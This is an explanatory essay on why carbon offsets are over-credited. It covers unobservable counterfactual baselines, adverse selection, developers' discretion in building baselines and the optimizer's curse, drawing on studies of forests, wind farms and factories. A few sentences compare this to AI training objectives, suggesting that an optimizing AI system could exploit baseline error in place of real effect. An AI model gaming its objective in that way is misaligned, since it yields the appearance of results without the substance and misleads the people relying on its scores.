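# Over-credited carbon offsets and the problem of optimizing against baselines nobody can observe

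## How a carbon credit is calculated and why its baseline cannot be observed

A carbon offset is a cut in greenhouse gas emissions in one place that someone pays for to make up for emissions elsewhere. Offsets are traded as carbon credits, each representing one metric ton of carbon dioxide (CO2) or the amount of another greenhouse gas that causes the same warming. Countries, companies and universities use credits to meet climate targets, but researchers have warned for more than two decades that many credits represent cuts that never happened. The underlying problem is that a cut is the difference between what a place emitted and what it would have emitted without the project, and nobody can observe the second quantity. Some objectives that researchers have written for AI systems include a similar unobservable quantity, as do claims about how much difference an AI model or a piece of safety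 research has made. People have earned money from such differences in carbon markets for decades, and the results are documented.

### From a project to a permission to emit

A project developer, often a company or a conservation group, first finds a way to lower emissions. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of the research on offsets, distinguishes projects that reduce existing emissions (capturing gas from a landfill), projects that avoid new ones (keeping a forest standing) and projects that take CO2 out of the air. The developer calculates the reduction using a methodology, a rulebook that a crediting programme has approved. The largest programme so far has been the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol so that rich countries could pay for reductions in developing ones. The non-profits Verra and Gold Standard and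 the state of California also run programmes. An outside auditor, called the verifier, checks the developer's figures, and the programme then issues the credits into a registry, which records who holds them. In most programmes the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and registries earn a fee for each credit.

What the buyer gets depends on the market. Where a regulator accepts offsets alongside ordinary emission permits, each offset gives its holder the right to emit one ton (Aldy and Halem, 2024, *The Evolving Role of Greenhouse Gas Emission Offsets in Combating Climate Change*). European firms used many CDM credits in place of permits until the European Union restricted the practice. California lets companies cover a small percentage of their obligation with offsets, and an international aviation agreement lets airlines use them against growth in their emissions. In an example from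 Romm and colleagues, Germany has to cut 100 million tons and funds a renewable energy plant in Cambodia that should save 10 million, so it needs to cut only 90 million at home. A company with a voluntary "net zero" pledge gains no legal right by buying credits. It keeps emitting and reports that the credits have cancelled the emissions.

### The formula

The calculation itself is short. In the form that Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, give it, with the words spelled out:

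credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage

The baseline is the developer's estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Leakage is emissions that the project shifts elsewhere, such as when a timber company that can no longer log the protected forest logs the one next to it.

In a hypothetical project, the developer forecasts that without protection, clearing a forest over five years would release 100,000 tons of CO2. Satellite images show that some clearing continued and released 40,000 tons, and the developer estimates that displaced loggers released another 10,000 nearby. The programme therefore issues 50,000 credits (100,000 − 40,000 − 10,000). If the forecast was wrong and clearing without the project would have released only 60,000 tons, the project prevented 10,000 tons (60,000 − 40,000 − 10,000) but earned credits for 50,000. The over-crediting ratio,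 credited reductions divided by real ones, is then 5.

The 50,000 credits therefore have two parts:

measured reduction = true effect + baseline error

The true effect is the 10,000 tons. The baseline error is the forecast minus the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the project. Here the error is 100,000 − 60,000 = 40,000 tons. Leakage estimates also have large errors, because displaced logging can occur anywhere in a world timber market, but the example treats leakage as known to isolate the baseline error.

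Better instruments cannot reduce the 40,000-ton error in the baseline. Suppose a ground survey corrects the satellite figure for actual emissions from 40,000 to 41,200 tons. The programme then issues 48,800 credits instead of 50,000, but the true effect turns out to be 8,800 tons, so the project is still over-credited by 40,000. Cullenward (2022) makes the same distinction in *Carbon Offsets & Net-Zero Climate Targets*, where he argues that developers and auditors can measure, report and verify what happens with the project, but nobody can directly observe the baseline scenario. Waiting does not help either, because even after ten years the only history to observe is the one with the project. Carbon taxes and emission caps avoid this problem because, as Aldy and Halem note, regulators check compliance against monitored emissions and don't need to know what a factory would have done otherwise.

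Programmes try to infer the counterfactual through tests of additionality. A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the payment. If a project would have gone ahead anyway, its counterfactual emissions equal its actual emissions, so its true effect is zero and every credit it earns comes from an error in the baseline. The American Carbon Registry, another non-profit programme, offers developers a three-part test. The project must go beyond what the law requires, go beyond common practice in its industry and region, and face a financial, technological or institutional barrier. Meeting these conditions is a reasonable sign of what the owner would have done without the payment, but not proof, and the consultants who assemble the evidence typically work for the party that wants the credits.

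### How researchers estimate the baseline independently

Researchers with no stake in a project can estimate a baseline from places the project did not touch. With matching, they divide the project's forest into small squares and pair each with an outside square that has similar slope, distance to the nearest road, earlier forest loss and other predictors of clearing. They use forest loss in the outside squares after the project began to estimate what would have happened inside without the project. Synthetic control treats the project as a single area. Researchers weight a pool of unprotected areas so that their average forest loss tracks the project's in the years before it started. They keep the same weights after the project starts and estimate its effect as the difference between its forest loss and the weighted average.

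Both methods assume that the project land has no important unmeasured differences from the land it is compared with. But land whose owner has already decided never to log may look the same in satellite images as land whose owner is about to start, and maps don't record what owners intend. If clearing moves from the project into the comparison squares, the project looks more effective than it was. Random assignment would address the problem of hidden intentions, but only 9 of the 65 studies that Probst and colleagues collected used it, and most of those 9 were about cookstoves.

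Two research teams separately evaluated the same 26 forest projects. One team's results imply that 10.5% of the credits were real, and the other's imply 18.5%. Their estimates for individual projects correlate at only 0.4. Probst and colleagues suggest that differences in method and choice of control group may explain the divergence. Both teams found that most of the credits did not represent real emissions reductions, but they often disagreed about which projects were worst, so the evidence is much stronger for the group as a whole than for any single project.

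Over-crediting ratios for single projects need particular care because the uncertain number is in the denominator. If an independent team puts the counterfactual for the invented forest at 65,000 tons instead of 60,000, the ratio falls from 5 to 3.3, and if it puts it at 55,000, the ratio doubles to 10. Unlike the developer, the independent team gains nothing from a high baseline, so there is less reason to expect its errors to lean one way.

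### How large the excess is

Probst and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to combine the independent evidence. They searched the literature for studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the project or the same factory in a period when it could not earn credits. From some 65,000 search results, they kept 65 studies. Fourteen of these evaluated 2,346 crediting projects, and the other 51 looked at similar schemes that had issued no credits. Programmes had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued, for the project types the team could quantify. They judge that 812 million of these credits probably represent no real reduction, which leaves roughly 16% that do and an average over-crediting ratio of about six.

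| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% | two studies of a few chemical plants, covering both gases |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | three studies, 48 projects |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | the same two studies as for HFC-23 |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | two studies, 52 projects |
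| Improved forest management, United States | no significant reduction, counted as 0% | two studies, 106 projects |
| Wind power, China | no significant reduction, counted as 0% | one study, 1,494 credited projects |

Of the 2,346 projects, 1,966 are wind farms in China and India, so the sample is less comprehensive than its size suggests. The Indian wind farms were left out of the 16% figure because the study behind them identified only the most obvious failures. Counting "no statistically significant reduction" as zero also lowers the estimate, since a noisy comparison can miss a real but modest effect. The 16% does not represent the whole market either, because it includes no studies of waste management or industrial manufacturing, and manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of all credits. Other omissions raise the estimate. The calculation leaves out forests that burn down after earning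 credits, and reductions that two parties both claim. It also uses the developers' own figures for carbon per hectare, which one study of 12 forest projects found to be 23% to 30% above the values in the scientific literature. For these reasons, and because of problems reported in project types they did not cover, the researchers consider 812 million a lower bound. The exact percentage could change a fair amount without changing the main finding, that most of the credits they examined were not real.

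Romm and colleagues judge the market as a whole more harshly. They argue that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more, and that the problems are "intractable" for most forest projects, renewable energy and carbon storage in soils. They think careful accounting could work for rigorous versions of cookstove and landfill-gas projects. Their review relies on Probst and colleagues for its central number, so it should not count as a second measurement. It also cites a 2016 analysis for the European Commission, which concluded that 85% of the CDM projects it covered were unlikely to deliver reductions that were both additional and correctly counted, even though the CDM had more oversight than any rival programme.

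### When a wrong baseline spoils the incentive

An inaccurate baseline does not by itself discourage anyone from cutting emissions. Suppose credits sell for $10 and the owner of the invented forest can prevent another 1,000 tons of emissions at a cost of $8 a ton. Doing so earns 1,000 more credits and a profit of $2,000 whether the baseline is 100,000 tons or 60,000, because the baseline is a constant in the formula and cancels out when the owner compares options. The baseline affects the owner's total revenue, but each additional ton prevented still brings in $10.

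This holds only if the baseline is fixed and the owner cannot choose it, influence it or leave the scheme. In *Bigger Is Better*, van Benthem and Kerr (2011) model what happens when owners can leave. Each landowner either clears a plot or keeps it as forest, and knows what clearing would earn. A regulator predicts those earnings with some error and uses the prediction to set the baseline. If the regulator wrongly expects clearing, an owner who would have kept the forest anyway joins and is paid for spurious credits without changing anything. If the regulator wrongly expects the forest to stand, an owner who was going to clear it can earn nothing by sparing it, so the owner stays out and clears it, and the scheme loses a reduction that the payment could have bought.

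Each condition has failed in carbon offset programs. Selection bias arises because those who gain from the baseline are more likely to join, and it affected Californian forests and Indian wind farms. Discretion bias arises when an interested party chooses among permitted ways of setting the baseline. Developers of tropical forest projects did this when they picked the land on which they based their forecasts. Influence means that the party being paid can change the baseline by its own actions. Some chemical plants, for example, produced more HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it.

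An optimizer is anything that searches the available actions for those that score highest on some measure, such as a firm seeking profit or a computer program adjusting its own settings. A proxy measure is a quantity people can calculate that stands in for the one they care about, as credits stand in for reductions. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracked its goal well enough tends to stop doing so once people make it a target. With credits, the score is the true effect plus the baseline error. A ton of either is worth the same $10, so an optimizer will pursue whichever is easier to increase. Developers train AI systems by having an algorithm adjust a model until it scores well on a numerical objective, and if that objective contains a baseline, the score has the same two parts.

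### When a wrong level does harm anyway

An overly generous baseline would do damage in a carbon market even if nobody could manipulate it, because buyers use credits in place of cutting their own emissions. Suppose that companies under a cap have to cut 100,000 tons and buy the 50,000 credits from the invented forest. They now cut only 50,000 tons themselves, and the forest project contributes its real 10,000, so the total of 60,000 tons falls short of the target by exactly the baseline error. Van Benthem and Kerr show more generally that if countries with a target of *A* buy *n* real credits and *m* spurious ones, global reductions are *A* − *m*. The real credits don't change the total because they only move reductions to where they are cheaper.

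In *The Additionality Double Standard*, the law professors Salzman and Weisbach (2024) argue that critics make too much of this problem, since any government that subsidises an activity pays some people for what they would have done anyway. The American tax credit for low-income housing has helped finance about 3 million homes since 1986. Developers would have built some of them without the credit, but nobody requires them to estimate how many. The clean-electricity production credit in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, worth about $51 billion over ten years, doesn't require such an estimate either. Tax specialists call the problem "buying the base" and mostly accept it. Salzman and Weisbach argue that offsets seem different only because people frame them as a polluter's promise rather than a public benefit. They note that housing credits are also limited in quantity and sold, and that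 when the credits pay for homes that would have been built anyway, families who needed a home go without.

Aldy and Halem reply that a non-additional offset can raise emissions, because its buyer skips a cut that would otherwise have been due, whereas a badly targeted clean-energy subsidy costs the public more than it should but does not raise emissions. In Salzman and Weisbach's own illustration, five worthless offsets under a cap of 100 tons lead to emissions of 105 tons. A builder who collects the housing credit for a block that was going up anyway gains no right to demolish another one. Salzman and Weisbach also imagine a developer who gentrifies a neighbourhood and claims that subsidised flats make up for the homes lost. That case is parallel, but the housing programme does not exist to support such claims, whereas offsets exist to compensate for harm elsewhere.

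Their argument is stronger when they say that the unobservable baseline is an ordinary problem of public policy. They concede that without a test, non-additional credits would swamp the market, because nearly every forest and farm on earth could claim to be storing carbon. They want simple tests that neither seller nor buyer can influence and that sellers cannot opt into only when the result suits them. They also look favourably on treating the payment as a contribution to climate protection, which Romm and colleagues recommend for most existing project types. The buyer would still fund the forest but would not subtract anything from its own emissions. A baseline error of 40,000 tons would then waste the buyer's money, as a poorly aimed subsidy does, but it would not give anyone permission to emit.

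## How voluntary participation biases an accurate average baseline

A programme can set baselines that are right on average and still credit far more emission reductions than it causes, because the errors no longer cancel out when landowners and firms choose whether to join. Economists call this adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where a policy priced for the average customer attracts those most likely to claim.

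### The arithmetic of joining

Write *t* for a site's true effect and *e* for its baseline error. The site earns *t* + *e* credits, and its owner joins if that exceeds *c*, the owner's costs measured in credits. Among sites with the same *t* and *c*, the owners who join are those with

*e* > *c* − *t*

This condition excludes the sites with the lowest values of *e*. If *e* averages zero over all sites, it must average above zero among those that join, unless every site joins.

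In the simplest case, the programme has no effect on emissions. Imagine 100 one-hectare forest sites whose owners have no plans to log. The baseline errors are spread evenly from −50 to +50 tons, and surveys, paperwork and the auditor's fee cost each owner the equivalent of 10 credits. The 40 owners with errors above 10 tons join. Their errors average 30 tons, so the programme issues 1,200 credits for no reduction, even though nobody lied and the regulator's baselines were correct on average. The owners only needed to know that the credits on offer were worth more than the cost of joining, and could decide to join without knowing that their baselines were wrong.

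The excess depends on how widely the errors vary between sites. If they ran only from −20 to +20, 25 owners would join with an average error of 15, and the programme would issue 375 spurious credits instead of 1,200. The average error over all sites is zero in both cases, so a baseline's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many spurious credits it will produce.

Setting baselines for larger areas can narrow the spread, and van Benthem and Kerr find that a larger scale makes voluntary programmes more efficient and reduces the payments they require. If the 100 sites had to join as a group and their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the error (a measure of its typical size) would fall from about 29 tons per hectare to about 3. The gain would be smaller in practice because neighbouring forests share a climate and a timber market, so the regulator is likely to misjudge them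 in the same direction.

### What a stricter baseline gives up

Suppose the regulator responds by lowering every baseline by 20 tons. The errors now run from −70 to +30, so 20 owners join and earn 20 spurious credits each. The total falls from 1,200 to 400 but stays above zero, because only owners whose baselines are still too high find it worthwhile to join.

Stricter baselines also turn away owners who would have made real reductions. We can add another 100 sites whose owners do plan to log, where joining would prevent 30 tons of emissions per hectare. These owners give up timber income worth 10 credits on top of the joining cost, so they need more than 20 credits to take part. With the original baselines, 60 of them join. The table shows both groups together.

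| Cut to every baseline | No-effect sites that join | Real-reduction sites that join | Credits issued | Real reductions (tons) | Over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 4,200 | 1,800 | 2.3 |
| 20 tons | 20 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| 40 tons | 0 | 20 | 600 | 600 | 1.0 |

Cutting the baseline by 40 tons brings credits into line with reductions but eliminates two thirds of the real reductions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what buyers do with the credits. Under an emissions cap, where only the spurious credits raise total emissions, the strictest baseline is best for the climate, but buyers have to make more expensive cuts themselves. If buyers instead treat the payment as a contribution, the 1,200 tons of lost reductions are a direct loss to the climate.

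### California's regional averages

California's forest programme is the best-documented case of selection on a regional average. Most of its credits go to "improved forest management", in which the owner of a standing forest commits to keeping more carbon in it, for example by waiting longer between harvests. The baseline is the average amount of carbon the owner's model predicts the land would hold over the next 100 years without the project. For a forest with more carbon than is typical, the baseline cannot fall below "common practice", the average carbon stock of supposedly similar forests in the region. If the forest already holds more than the baseline, the owner receives credits for the difference upfront. Because this baseline measures carbon stored rather than carbon emitted, setting it too low produces too many credits.

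*Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) examined 65 of these projects, which had received 102 million upfront credits, about half of all credits in California's offset programme. About 90% of the projects reported a baseline within 5% of the permitted minimum. The regional average therefore almost entirely determined how many upfront credits projects received.

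Those averages combine forests that differ because of climate rather than management. In the Southern Cascades, in northern California and southern Oregon, the average includes tanoak (192 tons of CO2 per acre on average), Douglas fir (123 tons) and ponderosa pine (60 tons), which grows in drier places. An ordinary forest in the wet western part of the region has about 30 tons per acre more than the regional average, so it qualifies for credits on the day it joins, even if the owner changes nothing. Almost all of the region's projects are in that western part.

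To estimate the excess, the researchers digitised the project records, which list the tree species on each site, and looked in the federal forest survey for plots with a similar mix. They recalculated common practice from those plots and applied the programme's rules to see how many credits each project should have received. One project in northern California, mostly tanoak and Douglas fir, had earned about twice as many credits as the comparison justified. The most extreme case was a forest of mixed conifers in New Mexico. The rules allowed its developer to register it as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the official average at the time was zero, and it earned 4.4 million upfront credits. The forest held less carbon than the average for plots containing its main species, so it should have earned no upfront credits.

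The journal version, *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, estimates the excess at 30.0 million tons (90% confidence interval 20.5 to 38.6 million) after subtracting the shortfall from projects that received too few credits. This excess was 29.4% of the credits analysed and worth about $410 million at the time.

The 29% covers only the error from comparing unlike forests. ProPublica's news report on the study pointed out that the researchers assumed every owner would otherwise have logged. The estimate leaves out owners who would have kept the trees anyway, so it is compatible with the studies in Probst and colleagues' review that found no significant reduction from such projects.

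The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the programme, rejected the study in *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021). It objected that the researchers had looked only at common practice and ignored the legal and financial limits on logging that owners must also include in their baselines. Those limits can only raise a baseline above the minimum, which would reduce the credits further, and in most projects they had hardly raised it. CARB also argued that the species comparison used fewer survey plots, that its uncertainty was unknown and that the choice of plots could have biased it. The published interval accounts for sampling error in the survey, and even its lower end is 20.5 million tons. The objection is stronger for single projects. In Alaska, where plots are scarce, the estimate for one large project ranges from slight under-crediting to over-crediting by more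 than a third.

The choice of plots may have been biased, so the finding needed an independent check. Nina Randazzo and colleagues at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group, provided one for the Southern Cascades. In *Improved assessment of baseline and additionality for forest carbon crediting* (2023), they used the same federal survey but a different method, which accounted for more of the variation in environment and tree species. According to EDF's *The importance of additionality and accurate baselines for carbon credit integrity* (2023), several credited projects there did not hold significantly more carbon than typical private management would have produced. The check confirms the problem in the region where it was most obvious, but doesn't test the figure for the whole programme.

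CARB's spokesman also defended the agency's approach more generally, in a news story that AlterNet republished. He called it "unrealistic and impractical" to expect regulators "to essentially read the mind of each project developer", and noted that a court had upheld the approach. He was right about the difficulty, but owners can still act on their intentions even if the rules don't take them into account. CARB said in 2021 that it would use newer science in its next revision of the forest rules. That revision was still only planned in May 2025, when the Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2025) assessed the rules and found some elements robust and others weak.

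Owners can also choose between markets. *Selection and Over-Crediting in Forest-Based Carbon Offset Projects* (Song, Aldy and colleagues, 2025) compares 34 forest projects in California's regulated market with 28 in the voluntary market, all in a region of 20 northern states. It uses survey measurements of the trees rather than the developers' reports. Before joining, forests in the regulated market had been gaining carbon relative to similar land, while those in the voluntary market had been losing it. Each market attracted the forests that its rules paid best. California pays a large sum at the start for carbon already in the forest, while the voluntary market pays more gradually for later growth.

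The team then simulated representative projects and found that the decisions to enter made financial sense only if the baselines assumed about twice the logging actually observed. On this evidence, the regulated projects achieved no additional reduction, and the voluntary ones issued about 1.8 times the credits they had earned. In the team's model, realistic baselines would end the over-crediting, but fewer owners would take part and total reductions would fall, as in the invented example above. That prediction relies on simulated payoffs, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

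### Wind farms that would have gone ahead anyway

The forest studies don't show what individual owners would have done without the payment. *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to answer this question for many wind farms in India without estimating their profits. If a developer built a wind farm without the subsidy, it must have expected to make money. A subsidized farm that is better in every respect that affects profit would have made money too, so it didn't need the subsidy.

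In the 2021 working paper, Calel and colleagues compared farms that opened in the same state and year, because those received the same electricity price and faced the same taxes. They counted a subsidised farm as clearly non-additional if it was at least as large as an unsubsidised one, on a site at least as windy, and no further from the grid. One such farm, at Jangi in Gujarat, had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer had finished a 7.5-megawatt farm in the same year without carbon credits, on a site that was less windy and three miles further from a substation.

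Of the 1,350 wind farms in the data, 472 were registered with the Kyoto Protocol's CDM. The data included a less profitable unsubsidised counterpart for 265 of them. Those 265 farms accounted for 28 million, or 52%, of the 53 million credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a lower bound on the share that went to non-additional farms, because some of the other 207 may also have been non-additional but lacked a suitable farm for comparison. India was a favourable test for the programme, because earlier analysts had expected carbon credits to finance many wind farms there that would not otherwise exist.

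Developers had to show that a project's rate of return would exceed a benchmark with the credits but not without them. They supplied the figures themselves, and the authorities could not verify those figures. Projects also earned more credits the more electricity they generated, so the large farms in windy places that least needed support earned the most. In 99.7% of simulations, a lottery among the farms actually built gave fewer credits to clearly non-additional farms than the CDM did.

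The 52% depends most on the assumption that a larger wind farm is always more profitable. A large farm needs more land and capital, so without the credits its developer might have built a smaller one. When Calel and colleagues allowed for this, the clearly non-additional credits fell from 28 million to 9 million, about 17% of the total. They also tested treating every subsidised farm as 20% less windy and 20% further from the grid than the data indicated, and about a third of the credits were still clearly non-additional. Both results still show substantial over-crediting, but "at least 52%" is a lower bound only if the original assumptions hold.

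A farm that would have been built without credits might still respond to them after it opens. Globus-Harris and Karney (2026), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets*, point out that a higher credit price gives its operator a reason to generate more power, perhaps by shortening maintenance stops. The farm's true effect could then be slightly above zero. Their model of a whole economy also produces errors in the other direction, because changes in energy prices can cancel part of the reduction from a project that did depend on the payment.

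### Firms that were already growing

Selection can also affect how emissions change after a project starts, which makes the project's effect harder to measure. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, studied Chinese manufacturers that sold credits through the CDM, mostly for capturing waste heat, improving energy efficiency or changing fuels. The firms' emissions rose by 49% over four years, although their applications had projected a 20% fall (VoxDev, *Paying to pollute*, 2025). Emissions also rose at firms whose applications the programme rejected, but by only 25%.

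Chen and colleagues attribute 35 percentage points of the 49% to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to apply and to win approval. Those firms would have expanded and emitted more even without credits. The other 14 points came from the projects themselves. More efficient equipment made production cheaper, so the firms produced more, while their emissions per unit of output stayed about the same.

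Even the 14 points mean that projects credited with reducing emissions had increased them. The programme did not count this increase because it based credits on changes in equipment rather than changes in the firm's total emissions. The split between 35 and 14 points comes from a model of how firms invest, so it is less certain than the observed 49%.

Not every test has found selection. Liu and Martin (2016) tested whether applicants' emissions had already been falling in more than 600 CDM projects in Indian manufacturing, which would have made it easy to claim a reduction. After accounting for firm size and industry, they found no evidence of this. This is evidence against one form of selection. It does not conflict with the Chinese findings, where applicants differed in how fast they were growing, and it can't rule out selection based on plans that had not yet affected emissions.

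### When the cheapest sellers change the least

A buyer with a limited budget will accept the lowest offers, which can make selection bias worse. The US Department of Agriculture's Conservation Reserve Program pays landowners a total of $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to stop growing crops for ten years and plant grass or trees, or create wildlife habitat. It awards contracts by auction, using a score that combines the landowner's asking price with the expected environmental benefit. It scores every bid against the same implicit baseline, in which the landowner would have farmed the land.

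Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, tested that assumption with satellite images. They compared landowners whose bids had narrowly won with those whose bids had narrowly lost. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the contract, so a difference in how they later used the land shows the contract's effect. Winning reduced the amount of farmed land by only a quarter of the area under contract, and three of every four narrow winners would have left the land unfarmed anyway.

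Rejected bidders had no contract, so their later land use also showed which landowners would leave their land unfarmed without one. Those who had asked for less money were more likely to do so. One would expect this if poor land is cheap to give up and its owner has little reason to farm it, and the pattern remained after the economists accounted for the characteristics they could observe. By favouring low bids, the auction therefore tended to favour people whose behaviour it would not change.

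Aspelund and Russo still conclude that the programme is worth having. They estimate that each auction produces a net social benefit of $126 million compared with no programme, though this is only 15% of what an ideal allocation could achieve. A score that also predicted each bidder's additionality, from information such as soil quality and the type of contract requested, would add $284 million. This remedy is more selective than lowering every baseline because it can penalise only the bids least likely to change anything. Its success depends on how well the observable information predicts what owners would have done without the programme.

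The favourable finding does not directly apply to carbon offsets, because an offset lets its buyer emit, while a wasted conservation payment doesn't let anyone farm somewhere else. The economists also model an offset market, and its benefits are almost as large as those of the best fixed price. But buyers in that model know what share of contracts is additional on average and pay accordingly, whereas buyers in real carbon markets usually count each credit as a full ton.

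### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Some of the excess would appear even if sellers had no private knowledge and never chose whether to take part. A buyer who picks the project with the largest estimated reduction will tend to pick one whose estimate is too large, even if the estimates are honest and right on average. This is because a project can rank first either because its true reduction is large or because its estimate is much too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

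If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate will be 0.85 standard deviations above the truth on average. As the options become more different, the best one has the highest estimate more often, so the curse weakens, but slowly. When each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the buyer picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, revised that last figure upwards from 0.22 after finding an error in their simulation.

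If three forests would each actually prevent 30 tons per hectare, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 20 tons, the highest estimate would average about 47 tons. With 30 such forests, it would average about 71. Searching more forests therefore makes the highest estimate less accurate, even though the estimation method hasn't changed.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind, and to move it further when the estimates are noisier. Suppose that real reductions across a large group of forests average 30 tons with a standard deviation of 10, and the estimates have errors of 20 as before. True differences then account for only a fifth of the variance in the estimates (10² ÷ (10² + 20²)). If a forest's estimate is 70, which is 40 above the average, the best guess for its real reduction is 30 plus a fifth of 40, or 38 tons. If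 the buyer has the right figures for the group, the adjusted estimates will be correct on average, even for the project that ranks highest.

The same adjustment does not remove adverse selection, because landowners know things that the estimates leave out. Suppose a regulator had adjusted its baselines so well that, among all forests with a given baseline, average emissions without the project would equal that baseline. An owner who planned to keep the trees could join and give up nothing, while one who planned to clear them would lose the income from clearing. Owners who planned to keep their trees would therefore be more likely to join, and the baseline would be too high for the group that joined. To correct it, the regulator would need to know how the plans of owners who join differ from those of owners who stay out. Aspelund and Russo could estimate something close to this only because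 the auction's records included bids from rejected landowners and satellite data showed what happened to their land.

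## How developers' choice of comparison area and forecast inflated forest credits

In California's forest programme, the regulator set the regional averages and owners mainly decided whether to join. Developers of tropical forest projects had more freedom because they built their own baselines. These REDD+ projects (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) earn credits by preventing clearing that would otherwise have happened. The first generation followed rulebooks that Verra had approved, which let developers choose a comparison area and the model that used its past clearing to forecast how much forest the project area would lose without the project.

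### How a developer builds the baseline

First-generation baselines are ex ante, meaning the developer forecasts deforestation in advance. In *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) reviewed the four rulebooks behind most projects, Verra's VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015. The rulebooks differ in detail but follow roughly the same six steps, and the developer makes choices in each of the first five.

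1. Pick a rulebook. More than one may suit the same forest.
2. Draw a reference area. A new project is almost entirely forested, so its own history contains little clearing to extrapolate. The developer instead picks other land that supposedly faces the same pressures. VM0006 and VM0015 generally require features such as slope and elevation to match the project's to within 10%, and VM0007 allows 20%. VM0009 sets no numerical limit.
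3. Measure past clearing in the reference area, typically over ten years, using satellite images that the developer has classified for the purpose.
4. Turn that history into a yearly rate. This can be a plain average or a rising trend. VM0007 also accepts a projection from population growth, and VM0015 accepts any kind of simulation.
5. Apply the rate to the project. VM0006 and VM0009 do this in proportion to area. VM0007 and VM0015 use a risk map, which ranks every patch of land by how likely people are to clear it. The forecast clears the riskiest patches first, and only the clearing that falls inside the project counts towards its baseline.
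6. Subtract the clearing observed in the project, convert the difference to carbon and deduct leakage.

The second step let some developers choose reference areas far from their projects. The Mai Ndombe project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which used VM0009, took its reference area from land about 650 kilometres away. That land appears to have had more people, better access to large markets and different causes of deforestation than the project area. VM0009 also fits an S-shaped curve to past clearing. The early part of the curve gets steeper every year, so a forecast that starts there can rise sharply in the project's first years even if local conditions haven't changed.

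Risk maps gave developers even more discretion over the baseline. West, Bomfim and Haya recalculated the baseline of a Brazilian project under VM0007 with two algorithms from a software package that developers commonly use. One algorithm placed 8,713 hectares of clearing inside the project over five years, and the other placed 320. Both calculations used the same rulebook and deforestation history, so the choice of algorithm alone changed the baseline 27-fold. The developer's official figure was 3,199 hectares.

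VM0007 and VM0015 require developers to test the risk map by using it to simulate clearing in a past period and comparing the result with what happened. Scores range from 0% (no overlap) to 100% (a perfect match). Early versions required a score of 40% to 80%, depending on the landscape, and one of them ruled out any project that fell short. Later versions of VM0007 tied the minimum to the share of the region that had recently changed, so a region where 5% of the land had changed needed a score of only 5%. In a review of nine projects, the best score was 11.7% and three were below 1%, yet all nine baselines had passed as "validated". High scores are rare in this kind of modelling because it is hard to predict exactly where people will clear forest, which is also a reason not to issue credits based on such predictions.

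*Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes one project that did better, the Suruí project in Brazil, which combined indigenous people's local knowledge with a properly tested model. Of 12 project baselines in the Brazilian Amazon, only Suruí's had a trend that agreed with an independent estimate. But illegal mining and cattle ranching later overwhelmed the project.

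### How far the permitted baselines differ

West, Bomfim and Haya also recalculated the baselines of four projects under all four rulebooks, using different permitted options to produce seven alternatives for each. The table shows cumulative deforestation in hectares.

| Project | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative | Developer's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, to 2018 | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
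| Peru, to 2017 | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |
| DR Congo (Mai Ndombe), to 2020 | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 (inferred from the project's documents) |
| Colombia, to 2020 | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |

On average, the highest alternative was more than 14 times the lowest, and 23 of the 28 were below the developer's own baseline. Pauly and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for companies that develop or sell REDD+ projects, also acknowledge that forecasting deforestation is difficult. But difficulty alone should produce baselines that are too low about as often as too high.

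The comparison shows how much freedom developers had, but it doesn't prove they used it to get the highest figure. The Brazilian and Peruvian developers could have claimed far more than they did. The Colombian baseline was almost three times the highest alternative, so the choice of rulebook can't fully explain it. The researchers used different forest data from the developers, and for Mai Ndombe they replaced the distant reference area with land around the project.

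### What picking the highest estimate adds

A developer can inflate a baseline without using a single biased method. Suppose four permitted methods each give an estimate that is right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that one error is below *x* standard deviations, and φ(*x*) for the height of the bell curve there. The probability that all four errors are below *x* is Φ(*x*)⁴, so the average of the largest error is

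∫ *x* · 4φ(*x*)Φ(*x*)³ d*x* ≈ 1.03

Reporting the highest of the four therefore adds about one standard deviation to the baseline, even though an auditor checking the chosen calculation would find nothing wrong with it. In the invented forest from earlier, the correct baseline was 60,000 tons. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 20,000 tons, the highest of four would be about 80,600 tons on average. After the same deductions as before, the project would earn about 30,600 credits, roughly three times its true effect of 10,000 tons.

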